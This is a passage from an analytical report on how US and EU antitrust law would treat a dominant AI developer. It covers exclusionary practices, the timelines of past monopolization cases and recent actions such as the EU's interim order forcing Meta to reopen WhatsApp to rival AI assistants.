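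Antitrust lawyers seem to have said little in public about OpenAI's dispute with Cursor. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, pointed out that Europe's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave, but not those whose provider cuts them off. If OpenAI were dominant, the *Android Auto* ruling might have helped Cursor more than those rules.

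OpenAI let the November deadline pass and announced a new agreement on 2 December. According to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the product, by then renamed Grok Build, would also get the Astra models in return for stronger protections on how SpaceX used them. OpenAI did not explain the change, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* noted, but a company with strong competitors has a commercial reason to keep its models in a popular coding tool. Leadco would have less reason to do so if it could replace the tool with its own.

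Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to its models in June 2025 after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, and two months later it withdrew OpenAI's own access, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems. If Leadco had such a clause, a court might find it exclusionary, but Leadco could argue that the clause only stops rivals from copying its models.

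### Choosing who gets the strongest model

Leadco might instead offer its best model to a few dozen chosen companies. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Mythos Preview, which it described as far more capable than any publicly available system. Only members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that looks for security flaws in critical infrastructure, could use it. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that an April analysis on the antitrust site ProMarket argued the arrangement could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, and that AI companies had a record of exaggerating security risks to justify restricting access.

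That claim would probably fail if Anthropic alone decided whom to admit. If the members helped decide, or agreed to keep the model from their competitors, a court would weigh the harm against the substantial security benefit of finding flaws before attackers do. Companies have little official guidance on which kinds of cooperation are legal. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and AI Central reported that they had not replaced them after a public consultation closed in May.

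American law also gives excluded customers little protection against unequal treatment. The Robinson-Patman Act, the main federal law on price discrimination, covers goods but not services. Under Article 102, by contrast, a dominant company may not put some trading partners at a competitive disadvantage by treating equivalent ones differently. If Leadco turned a bank away while serving its competitors, the bank could complain to the Commission. Leadco's best defence would be that it refused the bank for security reasons, provided it applied the same security criteria to every bank.

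### Reserving the chips

Buying 40% of the advanced chips and using them all is an ordinary purchase of inputs, even if rivals then run short. In a 2007 case against a sawmill company accused of overpaying for logs to cut off its competitors' supply, the Supreme Court held that the plaintiff had to show that the high bids made the company sell its own products at a loss, and that the company was likely to recover the loss later. A developer that made money from its chips would be safe under that rule.

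Leadco would run a greater risk if its contracts barred chipmakers or cloud companies from serving other AI developers. Courts look mainly at how much of the supply such a contract closes off. The judges in *Microsoft* wrote that a section 1 case usually requires closing off roughly 40% or 50%, but that a monopolist could violate section 2 with less. European courts accepted that British Airways was a dominant buyer of travel agents' services with a share of about 40%, partly because its rivals were much smaller. Leadco's share of chip purchases is about the same, so the Commission might not need to rely on its sales of AI models to show dominance.

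Slawson did not consider exclusive purchasing of this kind a significant current risk, because most AI companies either lacked the buying power or belonged to technology groups with their own supply. Leadco fits neither description, so a prosecutor would have to work out why it wanted so many chips. Slawson suggests that one warning sign is a company continuing to put computing power into a model that has stopped improving when it could profitably sell that power to others. Warehouses full of unused chips would be even better evidence. But outsiders have not seen Leadco's best model, so they could not tell whether it had stopped improving.

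### Favouring its own products

If Leadco required every buyer of its weaker model to buy its accounting software too, American courts could treat this as tying, which means selling one product only to customers who buy another. A plaintiff must show that the products are separate, that the seller has market power over the one customers want, and that forcing them to buy the other affects a substantial amount of business. In *Microsoft*, the court applied the rule of reason to software platforms because combining programs can make them work better. Leadco could make the same argument for building a model into its own applications.

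A developer could also exclude rivals less visibly, by giving their apps slightly worse service. Besanson and Celani expect AI developers to do this through slower responses, more errors, late access to new features and AI agents that pick the developer's own tools. Rivals would stay in business with a worse product. They propose an audit that compares the service a developer gives its own products with what it gives similar outside customers. The developer would need an objective explanation, such as its own servers being faster, for differences of, for example, more than 15% over a week. They do not think *Trinko* leaves American courts much room to impose such a duty.

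The EU courts are more willing to intervene. In 2024 the Court of Justice upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google for ranking its own shopping service above competing ones in its search results, though it accepted that a dominant company does not always break the law by favouring its own product. Italy's competition authority has also ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to rival AI chatbots while it investigates.

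### Selling below cost

American courts treat a price cut as exclusionary only when it is predatorily low, according to Law360's *Duke Energy Settlement Raises Key Antitrust Questions* (2026). Under *Brooke Group* (1993), the price must be below an appropriate measure of the seller's costs, and the seller must be likely to recover its losses later by charging more.

Suppose it costs Leadco $2 to process a million words with its weaker model, or $5 including a share of the cost of training. Most American courts would see no problem with a price of $2.50, because they usually compare the price with the cost of serving each extra customer. Under *AKZO*, the same price could be an abuse in Europe if it was part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. At $1.50, the Commission could presume an abuse without proving that Leadco could recover its losses. An American plaintiff would have to prove that.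 If Leadco's owners cared more about influence than profit, they might never raise the price, and the American claim would fail.

Leadco might not need to lose money in its twenty new markets. If its best model writes and maintains accounting software for a tenth of what competitors spend, it can charge half their price, drive them all out and still make a large profit. European courts would generally allow this too.

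### The spread into twenty markets

Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, would worry more about Leadco's overall position than about any one of these acts. They describe how Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft each dominate several linked markets, using data and users from one to strengthen their position in the others. In a competitive AI industry, they write, every layer of the supply chain, from chips to applications, would have several rivals, and no company would operate on more than one layer. They cite a study in which half of American listed companies disappeared within about ten and a half years, and they think these five have lasted partly because enforcement was weak or came years too late. They also think keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it.

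Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, compares this kind of early intervention to the arrests in the film, where police detain people for crimes they have not yet committed. He argues that most AI developers work with several large technology companies on non-exclusive terms, which gives newcomers the money and computing power to compete. Scholars have generally accepted that a monopolist can extend its power into a neighbouring market only in particular circumstances. Barnett also thinks digital leaders are easier to displace than regulators believe. Nokia and BlackBerry once seemed unbeatable in mobile phones, and the share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022.

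Barnett's evidence on contracts is a good reason not to treat every partnership as a threat, but it would be much weaker if one developer reserved the chips that the others needed. His examples of fallen leaders are less reassuring, because Nokia and BlackBerry lost to companies with newer technology, whereas Leadco would have the newest technology itself. But Stucke and Ezrachi's argument suits lawmakers better than prosecutors, who would still have to find an illegal act.

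An American prosecutor might have a stronger case by presenting the acts together. In 2024, a federal appeals court hearing a case against the power company Duke Energy considered a discount to one large customer and a series of moves against a newcomer as a single campaign, instead of testing each separately. The companies later settled. Some of Leadco's acts could support a similar case, but its better products would not strengthen it.

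The table assumes that Leadco has monopoly power over model access in the United States and a dominant position in the EU.

| Act | United States | European Union | What a prosecutor would lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the best model for internal use | Lawful | Very probably lawful | A market for the model, and exclusionary conduct |
| Refusing rivals access to that model | Lawful, unless a court accepts the essential-facilities doctrine | Illegal only under *Bronner* | Earlier dealing (US); proof that nobody else could build one (EU) |
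| Cutting off a customer that has become a rival | Rarely illegal | Possibly illegal under *Android Auto* | Proof that the developer had no business reason (US) or no security reason (EU) |
| Releasing the best model to chosen customers | Lawful if the developer decides alone | Possibly illegal discrimination | An agreement (US); proof of unequal treatment without a security reason (EU) |
| Reserving 40% of advanced chips | Lawful if it uses them; risky if contracts bar sales to others | Risky if it is dominant as a buyer | Exclusive terms, or proof that chips stand idle |
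| Tying its applications to its model | Possibly illegal | Possibly illegal | Proof that the harm outweighs the benefits of integration |
| Giving rival apps worse service | Rarely illegal | Possibly illegal | A duty to deal (US); measurements of the service (EU) |
| Selling below cost | Illegal only if it can recover the losses | Illegal below running cost, or with a plan to eliminate a rival | Likely recovery of losses (US); proof of the plan, if the price covers running costs (EU) |
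| Winning twenty markets with cheaper, better products | Lawful | Generally lawful | Exclusionary conduct |

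## What past monopolization cases show about time and results

Leadco is 18 months ahead of its rivals. A prosecutor with a good case against it would need to win before that lead became permanent. None of the ten cases below produced a finding of liability within 18 months. The quickest, against Microsoft, took almost 23 months.

Times for American cases start when the government sued, and times for the two EU cases start with a competitor's first complaint. The last column gives the time to the final ruling or, in open cases, to December 2026.

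| Case | Start | Liability | Remedy | Last appeal | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | Nov 1906 | Nov 1909 | Nov 1909 | May 1911 | 4.5 |
| Alcoa | Apr 1937 | Mar 1945, on appeal | Jun 1950 | Mar 1945 (liability) | 13.1 |
| IBM | Jan 1969 | None | None | None; the government dropped the case in Jan 1982 | 13.0 |
| AT&T | Nov 1974 | None; settled in Jan 1982 | Aug 1982 | Feb 1983 | 8.3 |
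| Microsoft | May 1998 | Apr 2000 | Jun 2000 (reversed); Nov 2002 | Jun 2004 | 6.1 |
| Google search | Oct 2020 | Aug 2024 | Sep 2025; final judgment Dec 2025 | Hearing due Jan 2027 | 6.1 so far |
| Google ad tech | Jan 2023 | Apr 2025 | Sep 2026; no final judgment by mid-Nov | Google plans to appeal | 3.9 so far |
| FTC v. Meta | Dec 2020 | None; Meta won in Nov 2025 | None | Hearing due Jan 2027 | 6.0 so far |
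| Google Shopping (EU) | Nov 2009 | Jun 2017 | Jun 2017 | Sep 2024 | 14.9 |
| Intel (EU) | Oct 2000 | May 2009 | May 2009 fine, annulled Jan 2022 | Oct 2024 | 24.0 |

The American figures leave out the investigation before each suit, which lasted more than a year in the Google search case. Even the Intel figure is slightly too low, because after losing most of the case, the Commission fined Intel again in 2023 for the conduct it could still prove. The General Court reduced that fine in December 2025.

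### Google search

In October 2020 the DOJ and a group of states sued Google over the contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and in browsers. Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022 to be the default in Safari. It had similar contracts with Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and with makers of Android phones.

Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal trial court in Washington, ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements alongside search results. Google handled roughly 90% of searches, and its contracts closed off about half of the market to other search engines. Mehta also found that Google had long been the best search engine, but he ruled that this did not excuse the contracts.

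In the Google search case, the government asked Judge Amit Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he refused in September 2025. He barred exclusive contracts but let Google keep paying for default positions, partly because a ban would have hurt the companies that received the money. He also thought the market had changed since the trial with the arrival of generative AI companies, which he considered better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been for decades.

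Most of his final judgment took effect on 3 February 2026 and lasts six years. According to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026), Google must give "qualified competitors", including some generative AI products, a one-time copy of its search index (its database of web pages). It must also keep supplying them with data on user behavior, such as which results people click and how quickly they return to the search page. For five years, it must let them show its search results and text advertisements in their own services.

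Google appealed in January 2026. Its brief opens with Judge Hand's line from *Alcoa* about the successful competitor, and the company argues that it won the market by building a better product. Several facts support this argument. Google already handled about 80% of American searches in 2009, before any of the conduct in the case. Its share is also 80% on Windows computers, where Microsoft's browser uses Microsoft's own search engine by default. In 2014 Mozilla made Yahoo the default in Firefox, saw users leave, and went back to Google.

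The government argues that Google's contracts denied rivals the users and revenue they needed to build something better. Most people evidently prefer Google to the weak rivals that remained, but that preference cannot refute the government's argument. Google's share of searches rose from about 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, though nobody has established how much of the increase came from the contracts. Google challenges the remedies on this ground, arguing that Judge Mehta could not assess whether helping its rivals was proportionate without a finding on how far the contracts caused its dominance.

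Two of Google's other arguments on appeal matter for AI. Google says the lenient *Microsoft* standard, which covers conduct "reasonably capable" of preserving a monopoly, applies only after a plaintiff has proved that the conduct was exclusionary. It says Mehta used the standard to decide whether the conduct was exclusionary. A ruling for Google on this point would make it harder to protect a young AI laboratory whose prospects are uncertain. Google also says the remedies should not extend to generative AI companies, because their products did not exist when the disputed conduct took place. If the appeals court agrees, judges would have less room to write remedies that cover the next market a monopolist enters.

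The DOJ and the states have appealed too. In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), the DOJ argues that Mehta put other considerations ahead of restoring competition when he refused to ban the payments. The states say Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* (Dreid, 2026).

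Meanwhile, rivals have been waiting for the data. Mehta declined to pause the data-sharing duties during the appeal because the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and the list of qualified competitors were "far from established". A technical committee was supposed to settle those details. *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026, nearly a year after the final judgment, Mehta said in court that he was concerned about how long the preparations were taking. In November the committee told him that Google could share search results with AI companies while preventing "grounding", which means using them to anchor a chatbot's answers in facts. Unless Mehta extends the six-year term, the time spent on preparation will shorten the period in which rivals can get the data.

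Both sides asked the appeals court for a hearing as early as 9 December, but the court chose January (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). The court usually decides about a year after a notice of appeal, but in this case it will take a year just to reach oral arguments. A ruling in 2027 could uphold the remedies, strengthen them, send the case back to Mehta or end it.

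### A market that changed before the judgment

Facebook, now Meta, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC did not stop either deal. In December 2020 it sued, arguing that Facebook had bought both companies to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", the services people use to keep up with friends and family. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the first complaint in June 2021 because the FTC had offered almost nothing to support its claim that Facebook had more than 60% of that market. In January 2022 he allowed a more detailed complaint to go ahead.

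Neither of those rulings mentioned TikTok. By the time the trial opened in April 2025, TikTok was central to Meta's defence, and Meta had filled its own apps with short videos from strangers. Meta's lawyers now say that posts from friends make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. The FTC had asked for an order against a continuing violation, so it had to prove that Meta still had a monopoly, regardless of its position in 2012 or 2020. He found that users treated TikTok and YouTube as substitutes for Meta's apps, and that Meta had no monopoly in a market that included them. The FTC has appealed with the support of more than two dozen state attorneys general. Meta replies that it "has no monopoly" in the present market (Koenig, 2026, *Meta Tells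 DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal*).

This can be read as a success for the market, since a newcomer did what the FTC could not. But nobody knows how Instagram or WhatsApp would have developed as independent rivals during the eight years before the FTC sued, or the five years between the suit and the ruling. The ruling did not decide whether the purchases were lawful when Facebook made them.

Delay hurt the FTC because Meta's position weakened. If an AI developer kept pulling further ahead, its monopoly power would become easier to prove each year, but a remedy would become harder to design and enforce. A prosecutor could therefore win the case too late for a remedy to be effective.

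### Where the years go

The Google search case will have lasted about 75 months by the January hearing. The first 35 months passed before the trial began, mostly in discovery, when each side demands the other's documents and questions its witnesses. The trial and the liability ruling took another 11. Mehta then needed about 13 months to hear evidence on remedies and decide them, and another three to settle the wording. The remaining 13 months will have gone to the appeal.

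Courts hold a separate remedy stage in large part because of *Microsoft*. In June 2000 a trial judge ordered Microsoft to split in two without first hearing evidence on that remedy. The D.C. Circuit reversed the order a year later, partly for that reason. Judges since then have had good reason to hold a full hearing, which protects the remedy on appeal but delays it.

In the same 2001 opinion, the appeals judges noted that just over six years had passed since Microsoft's first disputed act, and that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". They expected that by the time a court could judge such a case, the companies, products and market would probably have changed dramatically. The lawsuit itself was only three years old, and even a very quick court cannot recover the time that passes before a government sues.

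A fast court can shorten some stages of a case. The federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, which has a reputation for speed, opened its trial over Google's advertising technology about 20 months after the suit was filed. Judge Leonie Brinkema found an illegal monopoly in April 2025, but her decision on remedies came more than 16 months later. During closing arguments she said time was of the essence and worried that Google could not be made to sell anything while it appealed. A long expected appeal can therefore count against a breakup.

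Brinkema's order had not taken effect by mid-November 2026. Google and the DOJ agreed on the main duties but not on the details, according to AdExchanger's *Google And The DOJ Filed Their Proposed Final Judgments*. The order takes effect 60 days after she signs it. The DOJ wants Google to connect its advertising exchange to an open-source bidding system within six months after that. Google wants a year, plus up to two more years for other countries. If Brinkema signed in December 2026 and accepted Google's schedule, some changes could arrive as late as early 2030, seven years after the suit.

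Other plaintiffs may also have to wait. Publishers including Gannett and the Daily Mail have a related trial scheduled for April in New York, and Google wants to pause it during the Virginia appeal (Koenig, 2026, *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*).

*IBM* shows that a monopolization case can produce more evidence than a court can manage. The government sued in January 1969. The trial, which began in 1975, took some 700 days in court and produced more than 100,000 pages of transcript, while the computers in dispute went out of date. Robert Bork, a leading conservative antitrust scholar, called the case the Antitrust Division's Vietnam. The government dropped the case in January 1982, saying it was without merit.

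Open-ended investigations and two rounds of appeal take up most of the time in European cases. In *Intel*, the General Court upheld the Commission's 2009 fine in 2014. The Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017, the General Court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Commission lost its appeal in 2024. A third Google case, over contracts for search advertising on other companies' websites, may also be sent back to the General Court. The conduct ended in 2016, and the Commission imposed a fine in 2019. On 12 November 2026 an adviser to the Court of Justice recommended that the Court overturn a judgment in Google's favour and send the case back, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. Her opinion does not bind the Court.

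Under a 1903 law, *Standard Oil* went straight from the trial court to the Supreme Court, which is one reason the case took only four and a half years. A version of that route still exists, but the Supreme Court can decline to use it, as it did in *Microsoft*.

### What the remedies changed

The Supreme Court's 1911 decision split Standard Oil into 34 companies. At first the same shareholders owned all of them, so they had little reason to compete hard. By then, Standard's share of American refining had already fallen from about 90% to less than two thirds as new competitors emerged around the Texas oil fields.

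In 1950 a judge refused to break up Alcoa, but ordered its main shareholders to give up their shares in either Alcoa or its Canadian sister company. By then Alcoa had only about half of the country's capacity for making new aluminium, and Reynolds and Kaiser had most of the rest. They had gained that share largely because the government sold them plants it had built during the Second World War, not because of the judgment.

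Under an antitrust settlement, AT&T's local telephone companies became seven independent regional firms on 1 January 1984, despite objections from the Pentagon. The new firms had to connect customers to any long-distance company on equal terms. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% that year to less than half by 1996. Regulators had already let competitors such as MCI into the business, so the settlement was not the only cause.

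Microsoft had to disclose some of the technical details other companies' programs needed to work with Windows, and had to let computer makers hide its browser. The restrictions expired in 2011, and Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers throughout. Netscape, whose browser had prompted much of the case, had sold itself to AOL by 1999, three years before the final remedy.

In the EU, after the *Shopping* fine, Google let competing price-comparison services bid for places in the box where its own results appeared. Rivals complained that they now had to pay for visibility that Google had taken from them. Intel paid a €1.06 billion fine in 2009 and got the money back after the annulment. AMD, the rival that had complained, gained more from a private settlement, in which Intel paid it $1.25 billion six months after the Commission's decision.

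The two American Google cases have so far changed contracts more than market shares. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objects that two judges found serious violations but left Google with the businesses that gave it its advantage. He works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. The Department of Justice (2026) called the advertising ruling substantial relief, though Judge Brinkema had refused to order a sale and had set a term of six years instead of the 15 the department wanted. She did, however, accept that ending a monopoly is a proper aim of a remedy, which Google had disputed.

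No American agency has yet broken up a large technology company in the current wave of cases. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts no wins and three losses in attempts to win breakups, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

### Beyond the famous cases

The ten cases in the table are a small sample, and they became famous partly because they were long and bitter. In *A Statistical Study of Antitrust Enforcement* (1970), Richard Posner counted more than 1,500 antitrust cases that the DOJ brought between 1890 and 1969. Most concerned agreements between competitors, not single firms, and the government usually won its civil cases through consent decrees. A reader who looked only at the table would therefore overestimate how long an ordinary case takes.

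But the table is probably a fair guide to a case against a leading AI developer. Companies settle when fighting costs more than giving in. A developer that expected its lead to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars would have a strong reason to fight and could easily pay for it. AT&T settled only after seven years and most of a trial.

Research on the results of past cases is discouraging for both breakups and orders governing conduct. In *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2001), economist Robert Crandall examined breakups and found that only AT&T's had clearly increased competition. He thought regulators could have achieved the same result by requiring equal access to local networks. In *Injunctive Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2004), Crandall and Kenneth Elzinga, another economist, concluded that conduct orders had done little for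 consumers either.

Late remedies could explain both results, but so could badly chosen targets, if the government sued companies that were doing consumers little harm. The studies cannot separate these explanations because nobody can observe what the same industry would have done without the case. The European Court of Auditors, which reviews how EU institutions perform, came closer to blaming timing. It concluded in 2020 that the Commission's antitrust powers let it act in digital markets only after a problem had appeared.

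### Restraint while a case is pending

A lawsuit can change a company's behavior years before any judgment, an effect the table cannot show. IBM is the usual example. Before 1969 it included software in the price of its computers, which left independent software companies little to sell. In December 1968, while the DOJ was investigating and a month before the government sued, IBM announced that it would charge for software separately. In 1981 it launched a personal computer with an operating system from Microsoft, then a small company, and did not demand exclusive rights. Many historians credit the lawsuit with some of this caution.

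Both decisions have other explanations. Software was becoming expensive to provide, and customers who needed little of it were paying for those who needed a lot. The personal computer team had about a year to finish its product, so it bought parts and software from outside. IBM probably weighed the legal risk in both cases, but nobody has shown that it would have acted differently without that risk.

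Some argue that the antitrust case made Microsoft too cautious or too distracted to crush Google in the early 2000s. Bill Gates made a similar claim in 2019, saying that without the case Microsoft would have focused more on phones and people would be using its phone software instead of Android. He had an obvious interest in blaming the government for a business failure. Microsoft's behaviour towards Netscape, its original target, gives less support to the idea that the case restrained it. Internet Explorer kept gaining users while the case was in court and had more than 90% of the browser market by 2002.

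Google showed even less sign of restraint. The October 2020 suit challenged its contracts with Apple and others, and in 2021 Google renewed the Apple contract until 2026. Pending cases seem to have influenced companies' choices of new products or partners, but the suit did not make Google give up the contracts it was defending.

How much a company holds back during a case also depends on how much it fears a judgment. IBM and Microsoft knew they would have to obey any judgment against them. An AI developer that expected to gain a decisive lead before the last appeal would have less to fear, and a long case would give it a reason to hurry.

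## What competition authorities have done in AI markets so far

A competition authority can act while a case is pending instead of relying on the company's caution. On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp, although it had not yet decided whether Meta broke the law by banning them. The order came 237 days after Meta announced the ban, about a third of the time a US court took to rule against Microsoft. It is the best evidence so far that antitrust law can move quickly in an AI market, but Meta's power came from WhatsApp, not from having the strongest AI model.

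### How Meta closed WhatsApp to rival assistants

Since 2018 businesses have been able to connect their computer systems to WhatsApp, for example to answer customers' questions, and Meta charges them for various kinds of message. AI companies used the same interface to let people chat with assistants in the app, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and smaller services such as Luzia. *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 50 million people using ChatGPT this way. Meta had encouraged such services and given some of them technical support, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*.

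On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to bar companies whose main product was a general-purpose AI assistant from using the WhatsApp interface. A shop could still use AI to help its customers. The ban applied to new services immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026, which left Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, as the only one on WhatsApp.

Most of the dates in the table come from the Commission's announcements and *Reaching tipping point*, a commentary by the law firm Hausfeld. The hearing date comes from PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*.

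| Date | Step | Days since the change of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Meta announces the ban | 0 |
| 4 December 2025 | The Commission opens an investigation | 50 |
| 24 December 2025 | Italy's competition authority issues its own interim order | 70 |
| 15 January 2026 | The ban takes effect for existing services | 92 |
| 9 February 2026 | The Commission sends Meta its objections | 117 |
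| 4 March 2026 | Meta readmits rivals for a fee | 140 |
| 15 April 2026 | The Commission sends further objections | 182 |
| 5 May 2026 | Oral hearing | 202 |
| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders Meta to restore free access | 237 |

The European Commission might have issued its order sooner if Meta had not introduced the fee. Its *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026) dealt only with the ban. Meta replied on 2 March and replaced the ban with a fee two days later. The Commission concluded that the fee shut rivals out just as effectively, but it had to explain this in a second document, *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures* (2026), and let Meta respond again. The order came 97 days after the new policy. A company that kept changing its conduct could presumably gain more time in the same way.

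The final order makes it harder for Meta to price AI assistants out. Meta must apply the terms in place before 15 October 2025, which gave AI assistants free access, and it had five working days to comply. The Turkish authority also imposed interim measures, which forbade Meta to make access economically unviable.

### The test for interim measures

The Commission can issue such orders under Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main procedural regulation for antitrust cases. It must find an infringement of competition law "at first sight", so this finding can be provisional. It must also find an urgent need to act because of a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. Urgency is harder to establish, because the harm must be something the final decision could not undo, and one company's losses are not enough without harm to competition in the market.

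In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the European Commission applied the test and found at first sight that Meta had dominated consumer messaging apps across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) since at least January 2023. It also found that Meta had refused access to infrastructure it had built for other companies and previously opened to them. That reasoning closely follows the *Android Auto* judgment, which does not require proof that a rival would fail without access. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* notes that an authority can challenge the withdrawal of access more easily than a refusal to grant it in the first place.

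In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026), the commissioner responsible for competition, argued that the case was urgent because the market could have "tipped" before the investigation ended. She admitted that authorities had sometimes acted too slowly in earlier technology markets, and that this might have left dominant companies too entrenched to challenge. She also stressed that the order required little of Meta, which did not have to build anything, only to go back to what it had been doing until January.

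The Commission rejected Meta's arguments that chatbots did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that Meta's fee had restored real access, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta also called the order an overreach "subsidised by the many European companies that pay". That complaint has some merit, since other businesses pay for many of their messages while the order gives AI companies free access. But Meta had itself offered free access, and it changed those terms just as it was promoting its own assistant.

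The case for irreparable harm is stronger for the small services than for ChatGPT. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so if the two figures are roughly comparable, only about one in sixteen of them used it through WhatsApp. A start-up that reached most of its users through WhatsApp could have gone out of business before a final decision. The Commission's argument rests on those smaller companies and on future entrants, and it has to be partly a forecast because nobody could know which of them would have become serious competitors.

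### Why the Commission rarely uses this power

The Commission had used Article 8 only once before, in 2019, against Broadcom, which makes chips for television set-top boxes and modems. About four months after opening its investigation, the Commission ordered Broadcom to stop applying contract terms that pushed customers to buy only or mostly from it. A year later Broadcom accepted binding commitments, and the Commission closed the case without finding an infringement.

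In an earlier case, in 2001 and under the previous rules, the Commission ordered IMS Health to license its map of German sales areas to competitors, but a court suspended the order within months. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) describes interim measures as powerful but historically underused. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* attributes this to a legal threshold that lawyers see as hard to meet and a procedure with largely the same steps as a full case. In February 2026, Norton Rose Fulbright expected the Commission to propose shorter steps, but not a much lower threshold, in a planned reform of the regulation.

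National authorities can be faster. Italy's authority was already investigating Meta AI's place in WhatsApp when Meta changed its terms. It widened that investigation and, about a month later, ordered Meta to suspend the ban, which had not yet taken effect for existing services. Meta complied by charging rivals for access in Italy. The Commission initially left Italy out of its own case but added it in April. Brazil's authority issued an order on 12 January 2026, but a federal court suspended it soon afterwards.

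The European courts have yet to rule on the Commission's order. Slaughter and May, Meta's law firm, says Meta filed its appeal at the General Court in August 2026. *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026) describes the appeal as a test of the Commission's rarely used power to issue interim orders. An appeal does not suspend the order, so Meta would have to ask the court for a suspension, as IMS Health did. Otherwise it must keep WhatsApp open until the Commission reaches a final decision or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If the court annulled the order, the Commission would probably become more reluctant to issue another.

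### Investments and partnerships

American and British officials started with the deals between AI developers and the large technology companies that finance them. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information for a study, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. Its staff report, published a year later, covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, which together involved more than $20 billion of investment.

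The staff found that the cloud companies had gained rights to a share of the developers' revenue or profits, some influence over their decisions and, in some cases, exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The report warned that these terms could make switching cloud companies costly for a developer, reduce other developers' access to computing power and engineers, and give the investors technical information that their rivals could not get. It did not accuse any company of an offence.

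Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined several of the same deals under merger law, which in the UK can cover an investment that gives the buyer only "material influence" over a company. In 2024 it decided that Microsoft's small stake in the French developer Mistral and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic all fell outside its powers. It reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025, after 15 months. The CMA considered that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained actual control, so there was no new merger to review. A senior official said the decision did not give the partnership "a clean bill of health".

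Only one of these reviews assessed the effect on competition, although people often describe them all as clearances. It concerned Microsoft's deal with Inflection, a chatbot developer. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and paid for a licence to its technology. The CMA treated the hiring as a merger even though Microsoft had not bought the company, then approved the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

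The European Commission also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI, and it stopped looking into Microsoft's deal with Inflection after a court ruling on merger thresholds. Ordinary antitrust rules still apply to any exclusive terms in the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier in return for a right of first refusal on new capacity, and it gave up that right in October.

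In the partnership reviews, officials asked whether a rich investor had gained control of a promising developer. A developer with a decisive capability lead could choose among investors and set the terms, so the reviews provide little evidence of how an authority would treat one. The information the FTC collected could still help it understand such a developer.

### The private suits

In August 2025 two of Elon Musk's companies, X and xAI, sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas. Apple had built ChatGPT into the iPhone's software so that its voice assistant, Siri, could pass questions to it. The plaintiffs said the arrangement was exclusive and denied other chatbots the users and queries they needed to improve. They put ChatGPT's share of the American chatbot market at 80% or more. They also claimed that Apple had ranked their chatbot, Grok, unfairly low in its app store.

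The argument about queries resembles the government's case against Google's search contracts. Apple and OpenAI replied that the agreement was not exclusive and that iPhone users could install any chatbot. In autumn 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case, which let the claims proceed without deciding their merits. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would support a new version of Siri. That could weaken the claim that OpenAI had locked out its rivals, though it would not help Grok.

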